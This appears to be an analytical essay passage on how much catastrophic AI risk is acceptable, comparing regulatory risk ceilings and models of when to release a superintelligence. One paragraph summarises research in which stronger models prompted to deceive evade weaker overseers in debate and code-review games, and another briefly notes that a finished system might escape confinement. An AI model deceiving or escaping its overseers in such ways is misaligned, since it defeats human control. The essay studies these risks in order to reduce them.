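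Each company also has to decide where the computing power for safety will come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking it from customers with taking it from the research that makes models more capable. Slowing that research delays the day when it is finished and its computers can serve customers. In the baseline, customers are the better source only if they would get more than 63.5% of the company's computing power after that day. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. If customers give up services worth about two months of their average use, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder case. The calculation stops there because it uses a fixed budget for lost services. At a risk of 51% or even 14%, the stopping rule would almost certainly favour putting more computing power into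 safety.

### Deciding without knowing the optimum

Someone can know that more safety is worth buying without knowing where to stop. The developer facing a trillion-dollar loss should pay $100 million to halve its risk again whenever that risk is above 0.02%, because the halving then prevents more than $100 million of expected loss. Its staff could give estimates from 0.1% to 3%, a factor of 30 apart, and all support paying for the next halving. Jones takes the same position on the country's safety budget. He told Gilson that he can't give the exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

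This reply answers the complaint that the optimum is unknowable, as long as somebody has a project that reduces the risk. That condition matters because in some of Jones's simulations the risk is serious but the best budget is zero, since money does little to reduce the risk. A large expected loss is a reason to look for effective safety projects, but spending on an ineffective one is still a waste of money.

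The reply also gets weaker as the risk falls. After safeguards had halved the risk five times, the staff's estimates would range from 0.003% to 0.09%. Some staff would want to stop there while others would want to continue, and a better estimate of the risk might be worth more than another safeguard.

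## Setting a numerical ceiling on catastrophic risk

Cost-benefit reasoning can support accepting a 5% chance of catastrophe if the benefits are large enough. People who reject that conclusion often want a *ceiling*, a level of risk that no benefit can justify exceeding.

One reason to set a ceiling is fairness. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of killing all thousand residents of a nearby village, and makes a paint that is worth an extra $2 a year to each of its hundred million customers. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the customers gain $200 million. The plant passes a cost-benefit test, even though each villager faces a 1 in 100 risk of death every year so that other people can each gain $2. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on each person's yearly risk, the plant would fail however many customers it had.

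A ceiling also makes it harder for a company to justify a risky release by raising its forecast of the benefits until the release passes a cost-benefit test. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators should always consider benefits when they define a threshold, even if they ignore benefits when they apply it. A regulator could therefore allow hospitals more risk than firework displays, but a firework company couldn't win an exemption by arguing that its own display had unusually large benefits.

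Like a zero-risk rule, a ceiling can forbid the safer option. Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing a billion people, and an AI system that would stop it has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster of the same size. A ceiling of 0.01% would block the system and leave people facing ten times the risk they would face with it. A regulator can avoid this by limiting the net change in risk, but must then rely on the developer's forecast of how much good the system will do.

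### What a ceiling has to specify

A limit of "one in a million" is unclear unless it is known whose risk it limits. Regulators often set one limit on the chance that any given individual dies and another on the chance that a single accident kills many people. The choice between them matters greatly for extinction because everyone would die together. A 1 in a million risk to each person, which sounds small, would also be a 1 in a million risk of losing eight billion people.

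Whoever sets the ceiling must also specify which harms count toward it. American rocket launches used to have separate limits for flying debris, toxic gas and blast, each set at 30 expected casualties per million launches. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced them with a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits. A combined limit of 30 would have made the rule three times stricter.

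Koessler and colleagues also ask what time period, places and causes of harm a limit should cover, which is harder to decide for AI. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would miss an attack by a terrorist group that needs several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help. The limit probably has to cover harm anywhere in the world. It also has to specify which causes count, for instance by including attacks carried out with the model but excluding harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

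Where the danger already exists without AI, as with cyberattacks, they would usually limit the absolute increase in risk. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people. But the baseline can be hard to choose. If each company may count the risk from its competitors' future systems as part of the baseline, each can excuse its own recklessness by expecting the others to be reckless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes a simpler approach and asks companies to state an amount of harm, in deaths or damage, and its probability.

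In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, while companies have to show that they meet it. Governments often acted late. The United States, for example, passed its dam safety law in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the level, because most of the people at risk are outside the company. Ziosi and colleagues report that others propose taking advice from the public or from panels of affected groups.

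The table gives ceilings from several industries. Koessler and colleagues collected most of them from regulators' documents, and Behrens and Özcan give the American limits on core damage and large releases.

| Activity and regulator | Harm | Ceiling | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners (FAA, 1988) | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour |
| US reactors (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
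| US reactors (same) | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million | Reactor-year |
| US reactors (same, 1986 safety goal) | Accidental death of someone living nearby | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million | Year |
| UK nuclear plants (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2020) | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Plant-year |
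| Dutch nuclear plants (national regulator, 2020) | An accident that kills 100 people | 1 in 10 million | Year |
| US rocket launches (FAA, 2016) | Deaths and serious injuries among the public | 1 expected per 10,000 launches | Launch |

The limit for airliners looks 100,000 times stricter than the limit for reactor core damage mostly because the two use different units. The aviation limit applies to each kind of failure separately. It comes from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Roughly a tenth of these accidents were due to faulty aircraft systems. New designs were meant to do no worse than that tenth, or 1 in 10 million per hour. Dividing this by an assumed 100 ways for an aircraft to fail catastrophically gave a limit of one in a billion per hour for each.

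An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year at the combined limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour has a 1 in 3,300 chance of a catastrophic failure each year, about three times the reactor limit of 1 in 10,000. Over a full lifetime the two ceilings are nearly the same, at 0.75% for an airliner that flies for 25 years and 0.6% for a reactor that runs for 60. The harms also differ, since core damage may kill no one, while the loss of an airliner usually kills everyone aboard.

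Regulators set very different limits on the risk of large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for moving dangerous goods in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for Swiss tunnels and fixed installations. Regulators agree more about the risk to an individual, and many set the limit at a 1 in a million chance of death per year. But most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, so this agreement is weak evidence that 1 in a million is the right number.

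### Compton's three in a million

The best-known ceiling on the risk of ending humanity is the one the American physicist Arthur Compton is supposed to have set during the Second World War. Some scientists on the atomic bomb project had worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton, one of the project's leaders. She reported that he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

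The calculation almost certainly never happened. The physicist Adrian Kent investigated the story for *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) and found that the project's technical report on the danger gave strong physical arguments against a runaway reaction, but no probability and no basis for deriving one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in that work, about the calculation. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

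The limit itself is a little better supported. Kent knew of no correction from Compton, and reasoned that he would have made one if Buck had misquoted him on such a subject. But the interview took place long after the decision, and later versions of the story don't agree. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark and his colleagues call the story apocryphal and give the figure as three in 100,000, ten times Buck's.

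If Compton held this view, he was much stricter than a simple count of lives would require. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed an average of roughly 30,000 people a day. By that count, ending the war six hours sooner would have justified the risk, and ending it a month sooner would have justified a risk more than a hundred times greater.

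### The collider debate

Physicists faced the question again in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter and eventually consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists examined the danger. Both had theoretical reasons to think such particles couldn't exist, but they also looked for evidence in nature.

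One group based its estimates on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic ray strikes, which cause collisions similar to those in the collider. It calculated upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten-year run. The bounds depended heavily on assumptions about how strangelets form, and the most cautious was about 1 in 10,000, later revised to 1 in 100,000. The other group, at the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which stars explode, and its main bound was 1 in 50 million.

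In the first version of its paper, the group that used the Moon said that even bounds of around 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It dropped such language after Kent complained, and said it was no longer trying to decide what bound was acceptable. According to Kent, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation based on the revised paper.

These bounds are upper limits, so the true risk could be zero, and Kent thought it was if current theory was right. But he argues that anyone who relies on a bound alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound. With six billion people then alive, a risk of 1 in 50 million means 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number for certain, because a cautious society would rather lose 120 people for certain than gamble with everyone. No one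 would have permitted the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. So the bound of 1 in 50 million was too weak to justify the experiment by itself, and the bound of 1 in 100,000, which allows 60,000 expected deaths, was much too weak.

Kent then derived a ceiling from British rules on radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed group of people until it fell below 1 in a million per year. He assumed a typical accident would kill about five people. The world's population was about a billion times larger, so he divided the limit by a billion and got 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. He also roughly estimated that 10¹⁷ future people would never live if the Earth were destroyed. Counting them lowers the ceiling to 1 in 10²² per year.

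The step from five people to six billion is the weakest part of Kent's argument, because his division is right only if the British rule was meant to limit expected deaths. If the rule was meant to protect each exposed person, the matching ceiling on extinction is 1 in a million a year, a billion times looser. With six billion people, that ceiling would still allow 6,000 expected deaths a year, which few people would accept for a physics experiment. Kent's case against the collider bounds doesn't rely on the waste rules, so it is much stronger than his case for a ceiling of 1 in 10¹⁵.

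To the complaint that such strict limits would halt progress, Kent replies that nobody had tried very hard to meet them. More theoretical work and cautious experiments before the full run could probably have lowered the bounds a great deal. He grants that the benefits of research might justify some risk, but says this would be an argument for accepting the risk, whereas the public had been told the risk was negligible. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he raises the harder problem that the safety argument itself may contain a mistake, and that even a one in a million chance of this is alarmingly high when the stakes are global.

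Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which people may create an extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. A 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might not wipe out humanity, so the test allows a risk of up to about 1 in a billion a year. Kent thinks that one danger doesn't justify adding another. He points out that everyone now alive will probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't defend itself by saying that those deaths were negligible by comparison. People may also be able to deflect an asteroid.

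### Russell's ceiling and Tegmark's constant

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, applies a version of the asteroid test to AI. He gave evidence in December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He said humanity would accept a level "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" as reasonable.

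According to The New World, Russell also says that people accept a one in a million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown because the benefit is clear, and that AI developers should likewise have to prove that the risk of losing control is below a fixed limit. However, the American limit for damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000, and one in a million is the limit for a large release of radioactivity.

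Russell's ceiling is lenient by the standards of other industries. In a world of eight billion people, it allows 80 expected deaths a year. It is ten million times looser than Kent's 1 in 10¹⁵. American nuclear regulators aimed to keep a plant's risk to its neighbours at a thousandth of the accident risk those neighbours already faced, while Russell would let AI be about as dangerous as asteroids. Following the nuclear example would have put his ceiling at a thousandth of the asteroid risk, or 1 in 100 billion a year.

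The New World also reports that some AI executives acknowledge an extinction risk closer to 1 in 10. Their figure is a total, so it has to be converted to a yearly rate to compare it with Russell's ceiling. If the danger is spread over ten years, the yearly risk is about 1%, a million times his ceiling. He thinks the people running these companies have no right to take this risk, and has warned that they are playing "Russian roulette", as Bove reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026).

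Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence, which he calls the Compton constant, before they build it. PC Gamer quotes him as saying it's "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", and reports his own estimate as 90%. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, this would create political pressure for safety rules.

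In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Tegmark and his colleagues explored how such a calculation might work. They had AI models of differing strength play four games in which one model tries to catch or control another, for example by judging a debate or finding a flaw hidden in a program. They then estimated how often a weaker model would succeed against one rated 400 Elo points higher. Elo is a rating system from chess, where a player with that lead should score about 91%. The estimates ranged from 9.4% in a war game to 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

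That means control would fail in 48% to 91% of cases, but these rates come from simplified games in which the researchers had prompted models to deceive. The paper presents its method as a first step and says that more realistic tests would give a better estimate. The constant also has no unit of time, because it covers a single attempt at control. If each attempt had a 10% risk of failure and one attempt were made a year, the chance of losing control would reach 50% within 6.6 years.

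Tegmark's proposed measurement needs a ceiling, because a company could otherwise publish a Compton constant of 10% and release its system the next day. In Buck's account, Compton had already chosen the level of risk at which he would stop.

### From a ceiling to a test

An AI company can't easily check its system against a limit of 1 in 100 million, or even 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues recommend using such limits, which they call risk thresholds, to help set *capability thresholds*. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers already express their limits mostly as capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues worry that the companies chose these levels by considering whether an ability could cause great harm, but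 not how likely that harm was.

In an invented example, a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts believe that ten groups attempt one each year, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, for a total of about 1%. A model that raises each group's chance by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.11%, adds 0.1 points and just meets the limit, so the capability threshold is a one-tenth improvement. Testers can look for that by giving similar laboratory tasks to people with and without the model.

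This method doesn't remove the uncertainty. If 100 groups are trying instead of ten, the same model adds a percentage point to the risk, and it still passes the capability test. But the analysts can make their estimates before anyone has a finished model to sell, and outsiders can examine each assumption separately. Koessler and colleagues also suggest asking different experts about different stages of an attack, so that no single expert can easily steer the total towards a convenient answer.

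Whoever chooses the level of risk faces three trade-offs in their framework:

- **Harms against benefits.** Shipping regulators took the ratio of deaths to economic benefit in aviation, which has good records, and applied it to ships. They measured the benefit by company revenue. That would work badly for AI, since a company may earn little from a scientific discovery that helps everyone.
- **Safety against its cost.** A regulator can allow more risk where safety is expensive. Or it can fix an upper limit regardless of cost and apply the ALARP test below it.
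- **One kind of error against the other.** A strict limit will block some safe systems, and a loose one will let through some dangerous ones. Koessler and colleagues favour a wider margin of safety when the harm is larger or harder to reverse.

The Dutch nuclear limit includes such a margin. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, so the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred. Extending the formula to eight billion deaths gives about 1 in 6 × 10²² a year, which is even stricter than Kent's ceiling when future generations are counted. Nobody designed the formula for accidents that large, and the result mainly shows how quickly a modest aversion to large accidents tightens the limit as deaths increase.

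Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to settle a decision alone, so they recommend weighing a risk threshold alongside other considerations rather than treating it as a true ceiling. Under their approach, a company could even keep a capability threshold that seemed to allow too much risk, if the capabilities were valuable enough. This is sensible when estimates are bad, but it again lets a company accept too much risk because of the benefits, which a ceiling is supposed to prevent.

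### What surveys have asked

Surveys about AI risk usually ask how likely people think a disaster is, or how worried they are, not how much risk they would accept. A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer among the 1,321 who responded to that question was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These answers are estimates of the risk, and a researcher who answered 5% might think that is far too high to accept.

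American polls from September 2026 have the same limitation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These answers suggest that many people would accept some risk, but they don't show how much.

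University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The university puts the risk of death in aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and says experts assess the risk from AI as at least 4,000 times higher. This multiple depends on how much use of AI counts as one flight. Noetel (2026), in an article on the survey, adds that nine in ten respondents said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

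A limit of 150 expected deaths a year among eight billion people corresponds to a ceiling on annual extinction risk of about 1 in 53 million, within a factor of two of Russell's figure. This match is a coincidence and not something to rely on. People who said they want AI to be as safe as flying were probably not thinking about extinction, and survey respondents give up nothing by asking for safety. A better question would ask for the highest risk of a specified harm over a given period that the person would accept for a particular benefit.

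### Do other industries' ceilings apply to AI?

The main objection to borrowing these numbers is that the industries they come from had advantages that AI lacks. Aviation regulators could derive the one-in-a-billion figure from millions of hours of flying and later check whether aircraft met it. American nuclear regulators compared reactors with coal plants, and a country that turned down an unsafe reactor could still generate electricity in other ways. AI has no record of catastrophes to calculate a rate from, and there may be no other way to get some of what a superintelligence could provide. Behrens and Özcan, who favour strict thresholds for AI, accept that no other sector shares all of AI's key features.

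Supporters of strict ceilings reply that these differences make AI more worrying. If society limits the risk of damage to a reactor core, which may kill nobody, to 1 in 10,000, it should set a far lower limit on the risk of killing everybody. They also find a missing safety record an odd reason for leniency, since regulators wouldn't let an airline carry passengers on an aircraft that had never flown just because nobody could calculate its crash rate.

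The reply is right that the limit for AI should be stricter, but it can't show how much stricter. The same concern about large accidents leads Russell to a limit of 1 in 100 million and Kent to 1 in 10¹⁵. The reply also understates how much the lack of a safe alternative matters, because a less careful developer abroad may build the system that a regulator refuses. If developers can't demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in 100 million, Russell's ceiling is in practice a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

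For now, the choice between these numbers makes little difference to whether superintelligence is an acceptable risk. The median researcher's estimate of 5%, spread evenly over 50 years, is a risk of 0.1% a year. That is 100,000 times Russell's ceiling and ten times the level that British regulators consider unacceptable for a single member of the public living near a nuclear plant. Even a ceiling ten thousand times looser than Russell's would rule out a risk this high.

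## Deciding once, with no second try

The yearly limits on aircraft and reactors suit risks that people take repeatedly. The first release of a superintelligence may happen only once, so good and bad luck can't average out, and if it ends in extinction, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

Developers therefore have to make the system safe before they release it, mainly by waiting while research continues. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a system released with no safety research is almost certain to be misaligned, and more research time before release makes it more likely to be aligned. But people face other dangers while developers wait.

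### Binder's rule for when to release

The simplest way to balance the two dangers is a 2021 model by the researcher Damon Binder, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes as minimalist. Binder assumes that humanity faces a background risk of extinction of *d* a year, from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar dangers, and that a superintelligence that works would end it. Releasing the system at time *t* destroys humanity with probability *r*(*t*), which safety research lowers at a rate of *g* a year. The chance that humanity comes through both dangers is

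*S*(*t*) = e^(−*dt*) · (1 − *r*(*t*))

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the release, and the second is the chance that the release goes well.

Over a short further wait, safety research lowers the release risk at a rate of *g* × *r* a year. Meanwhile, a background disaster could strike before a release that would have gone well, and the rate of that loss is *d* × (1 − *r*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal, and it is time to release, when

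*r* = *d*/(*d* + *g*)

If the release risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 1% when the background risk is 0.1% a year, and about 9% when it is 1% a year.

Suppose the release risk starts at 50%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity should wait about 39 years, until the release risk is down to 1%. Its chance of surviving is then 95%, compared with 50% if the developer releases immediately. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best wait is 17 years and the chance of surviving is 77%.

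Unlike the cost-benefit rules, this rule doesn't require putting a price on a human life, because it compares options by humanity's chance of survival. An uncomfortable consequence is that if the background risk never goes away, release eventually becomes the better option however dangerous the system is, because a species that faces even a small constant risk will die out in the end. Slow research has a similar effect. If safety work lowers the release risk by only 0.1% a year and the background risk is also 0.1%, the threshold for release is 50%.

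The weakest input is the background risk, which nobody can measure. When that risk is small, the threshold is almost proportional to it. If asteroids were the only danger, at about one in a billion a year, the threshold would be about 1 in 100 million. Binder's model also assumes that only superintelligence can end the background risk. If arms control could halve that risk, the threshold would fall by about half, and humanity could justify waiting longer.

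### Why people in danger accept more risk

Different actors will put different numbers into Binder's formula. A government that fears a nuclear attack may care mostly about its own survival, and put its background risk at 1% a year even though the risk of human extinction is only 0.1%. It would then release a system with a 9% chance of killing everyone, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the chance fell to 1%.

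This means a safety advance can make the world more dangerous. Suppose a cautious developer has a system with a 2% risk and will release it in seven years, when the risk has fallen to 1%. The threatened government has a cruder system with a 30% risk, and would need about 12 years of its own research to reduce that to 9%. The developer releases first, and the total risk, including seven years of background risk, is about 1.7%. But if the developer publishes a technique that immediately cuts the government's risk to 9%, the government releases its system at once, and the total risk is 9%.

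Binder calls this a risk compensation effect. The effect is a poor reason to keep safety research secret in general. If the same technique had cut the government's risk to 0.5%, publishing it would have made everyone safer. Publication does harm when an advance lowers the risk enough for the boldest actor to decide to release, but not enough to make the release sensible for humanity.

Competition can raise the threshold much further, because a company may count its rivals as part of the background risk. Suppose a company thinks a reckless competitor has a 10% chance each year of destroying the world, and that releasing its own system first would prevent this. If the risk from its own release falls by 10% a year, the formula gives it a threshold of 50%.

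*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested for this kind of pressure in people. Participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought larger rewards and faster progress, but raised the participant's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The experimenters varied the maximum risk across three versions of the game to separate its effect from the effects of participants' attitudes to risk and their position in the race. It found that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. Reckless winners in the game harmed only themselves, whereas much of the harm in a real race would fall on other people, which gives each racer even less reason to be careful.

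### Surgery or Russian roulette

Stuart Russell compares AI executives to people playing Russian roulette, which implies that humanity would be safe if they put the gun down. Bostrom disagrees, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, he gains many years in better health. Without it, he has perhaps months to live.

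Bostrom's simplest calculation compares releasing a superintelligence now with never releasing one. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful release would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the release has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

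(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If a successful release raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 97% figure is the risk at which a release stops raising life expectancy, on his assumptions. He doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable, and said in the online discussion of the paper that reading the result that way would risk being "highly misleading". The paper considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

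A reader in the same discussion pointed out that the formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, even though the survivors could have children and rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to proceed, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Those are reasons to think the killing plan is worse in some ways, but the formula still gives no extra weight to human extinction.

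### Choosing the date

A heart patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's next model is close to Binder's, but it counts the years of life that people now alive can expect. Let *m*₀ be their yearly death rate before the release, which is 1/40 or 2.5%, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, which is 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. In the notation of Binder's model, their expected remaining life if the release happens at time *t* is

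(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *r*(*t*))/*m*₁

The first term counts the years before the release. The second multiplies a person's chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if the release happens when the risk has fallen to

*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *g*)

Apart from the small *m*₁, this is Binder's formula with ordinary death in place of extinction. If the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, ordinary death is 25 times as likely as extinction. The threshold is therefore 19% instead of 1% when the release risk falls by 10% a year.

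The table gives that threshold for four rates of safety progress, along with Bostrom's best waiting times.

| Yearly fall in risk | Release when risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
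| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The case for an early release is stronger when safety progress is either very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The wait is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

The model so far gives the same value to a year of life in the distant future as to next year. Someone who discounts later years at 3% a year values the extra centuries less, and so has less reason to hurry. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, this discounting changes the recommendation from releasing immediately to waiting 29 years.

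A better life after the release shortens the waits, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, a person with the same discount rate shouldn't want an immediate release if the risk is above 34% and falling by 10% a year. The gain from a better chance of getting that life would outweigh the loss from waiting a little. So even an enormous benefit doesn't justify skipping safety work that makes the benefit more likely.

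The best date also varies from person to person. By the same formula, without discounting, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of 48%, while someone with 60 years left should accept only 13%. The same effect makes a threatened government willing to take more risk. Bostrom concludes that old, ill and poor people should generally prefer an earlier release, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should also bring the release forward.

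### Pausing with the finished system

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems. Bostrom expects a burst of progress when they can examine the finished system in confinement and use it to help with their work, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 20% falls to 14% after 3.6 months and about 10% after 1.3 years, which is the best time to release in the model. Another five years of work would only reduce it to 8%.

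Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before releasing it. In a similar scenario, the system is five years away and the risk again starts at 20%. If developers could speed up the work without limit, the best plan under the model would be to finish the system now, pause for 1.3 years, and release it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

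The length of the pause mostly reflects the schedule Bostrom assumed. In the scenario where the system is ready now, every wait the model recommends is 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which his assumed rate of progress drops. If the early burst of progress lasted five years, the recommended pauses would probably be longer. The schedule is untested, because nobody has had a finished superintelligence to study. Building quickly also makes sense only if the system can do little harm before its official release. A model that might escape or be stolen is dangerous as soon as it exists.

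*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late pauses of the same length and finds that either can be better. A late pause has the advantage that stronger models can make safety research more productive, and later findings have less time to go out of date. But it leaves the earlier stages of development unprotected. Bostrom's advice is sound if most of the danger comes at release, but much weaker if a good deal of it comes during development.

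### Letting tests decide

Although people can't learn from an extinction, they can learn from tests before releasing a system. In Bostrom's last model, decision-makers don't know how risky the finished system is, and they consider seven levels of risk equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. Each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. They then revise their estimate and decide whether to release the system or keep working.

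In the model, the best policy lets the release date depend on test results. On the same schedule as before, release is delayed by an average of 1.4 years for a system with a true risk of 1%, and 8.9 years for one with a true risk of 99%. Without tests, the best plan is to release after 3.9 years whatever the true risk is. Testing lowers the average risk at release from 22.9% to 20.6%.

Testing doesn't always make the release safer. In a scenario with faster progress in the later years, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at release from 15.4% to 16.9%. People alive today still gain on balance, because they don't spend years waiting for a system that was already fairly safe.

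These risks are still enormous, in part because the seven possible starting risks average 50%. Bostrom also assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results. A company that has already announced its release date may be unwilling to do this.

### If the future beyond present people counts

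Most critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that it counts only people now alive. One said in the online discussion that any earlier generation reasoning this way would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom answered that he doesn't think this moral view is correct as it stands, but that its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more complex view. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they weigh all possible future people equally. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That reply is convincing, because a government can spend most of its budget on its present citizens and still regard the end of its country as a disaster.

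Even a modest concern for later generations justifies a much longer wait in Bostrom's timing model. Another reader rebuilt the model, correcting a misprint in one of its tables, and asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people now alive do best by waiting eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, and the risk at release falls from 19% to about 6%. Still, about a quarter of the people now alive would die during the longer wait.

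If only humanity's survival matters, we get Binder's answer. With a starting risk of 50%, a yearly fall of 10% and a background risk of 0.1%, the best wait is 39 years instead of nine. At Bostrom's death rate, more than 60% of people alive today would die before the release. So the disagreement between a threshold of 1% and one of 19% is mostly about whose survival counts, and better estimates of the danger from AI wouldn't settle it.

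Bostrom himself used to put great weight on the future. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year. On the 2013 valuation, a year's delay would therefore be justified even if it lowered existential risk by only that much.

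### Häggström's other criticisms

Häggström also thinks the paper ignores what people want. If people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects that most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because the young want their grandparents to live to see the cures while the old want their grandchildren to be safe. That argument leaves out people who want humanity to continue after them, or who don't want to live for 1,400 years.

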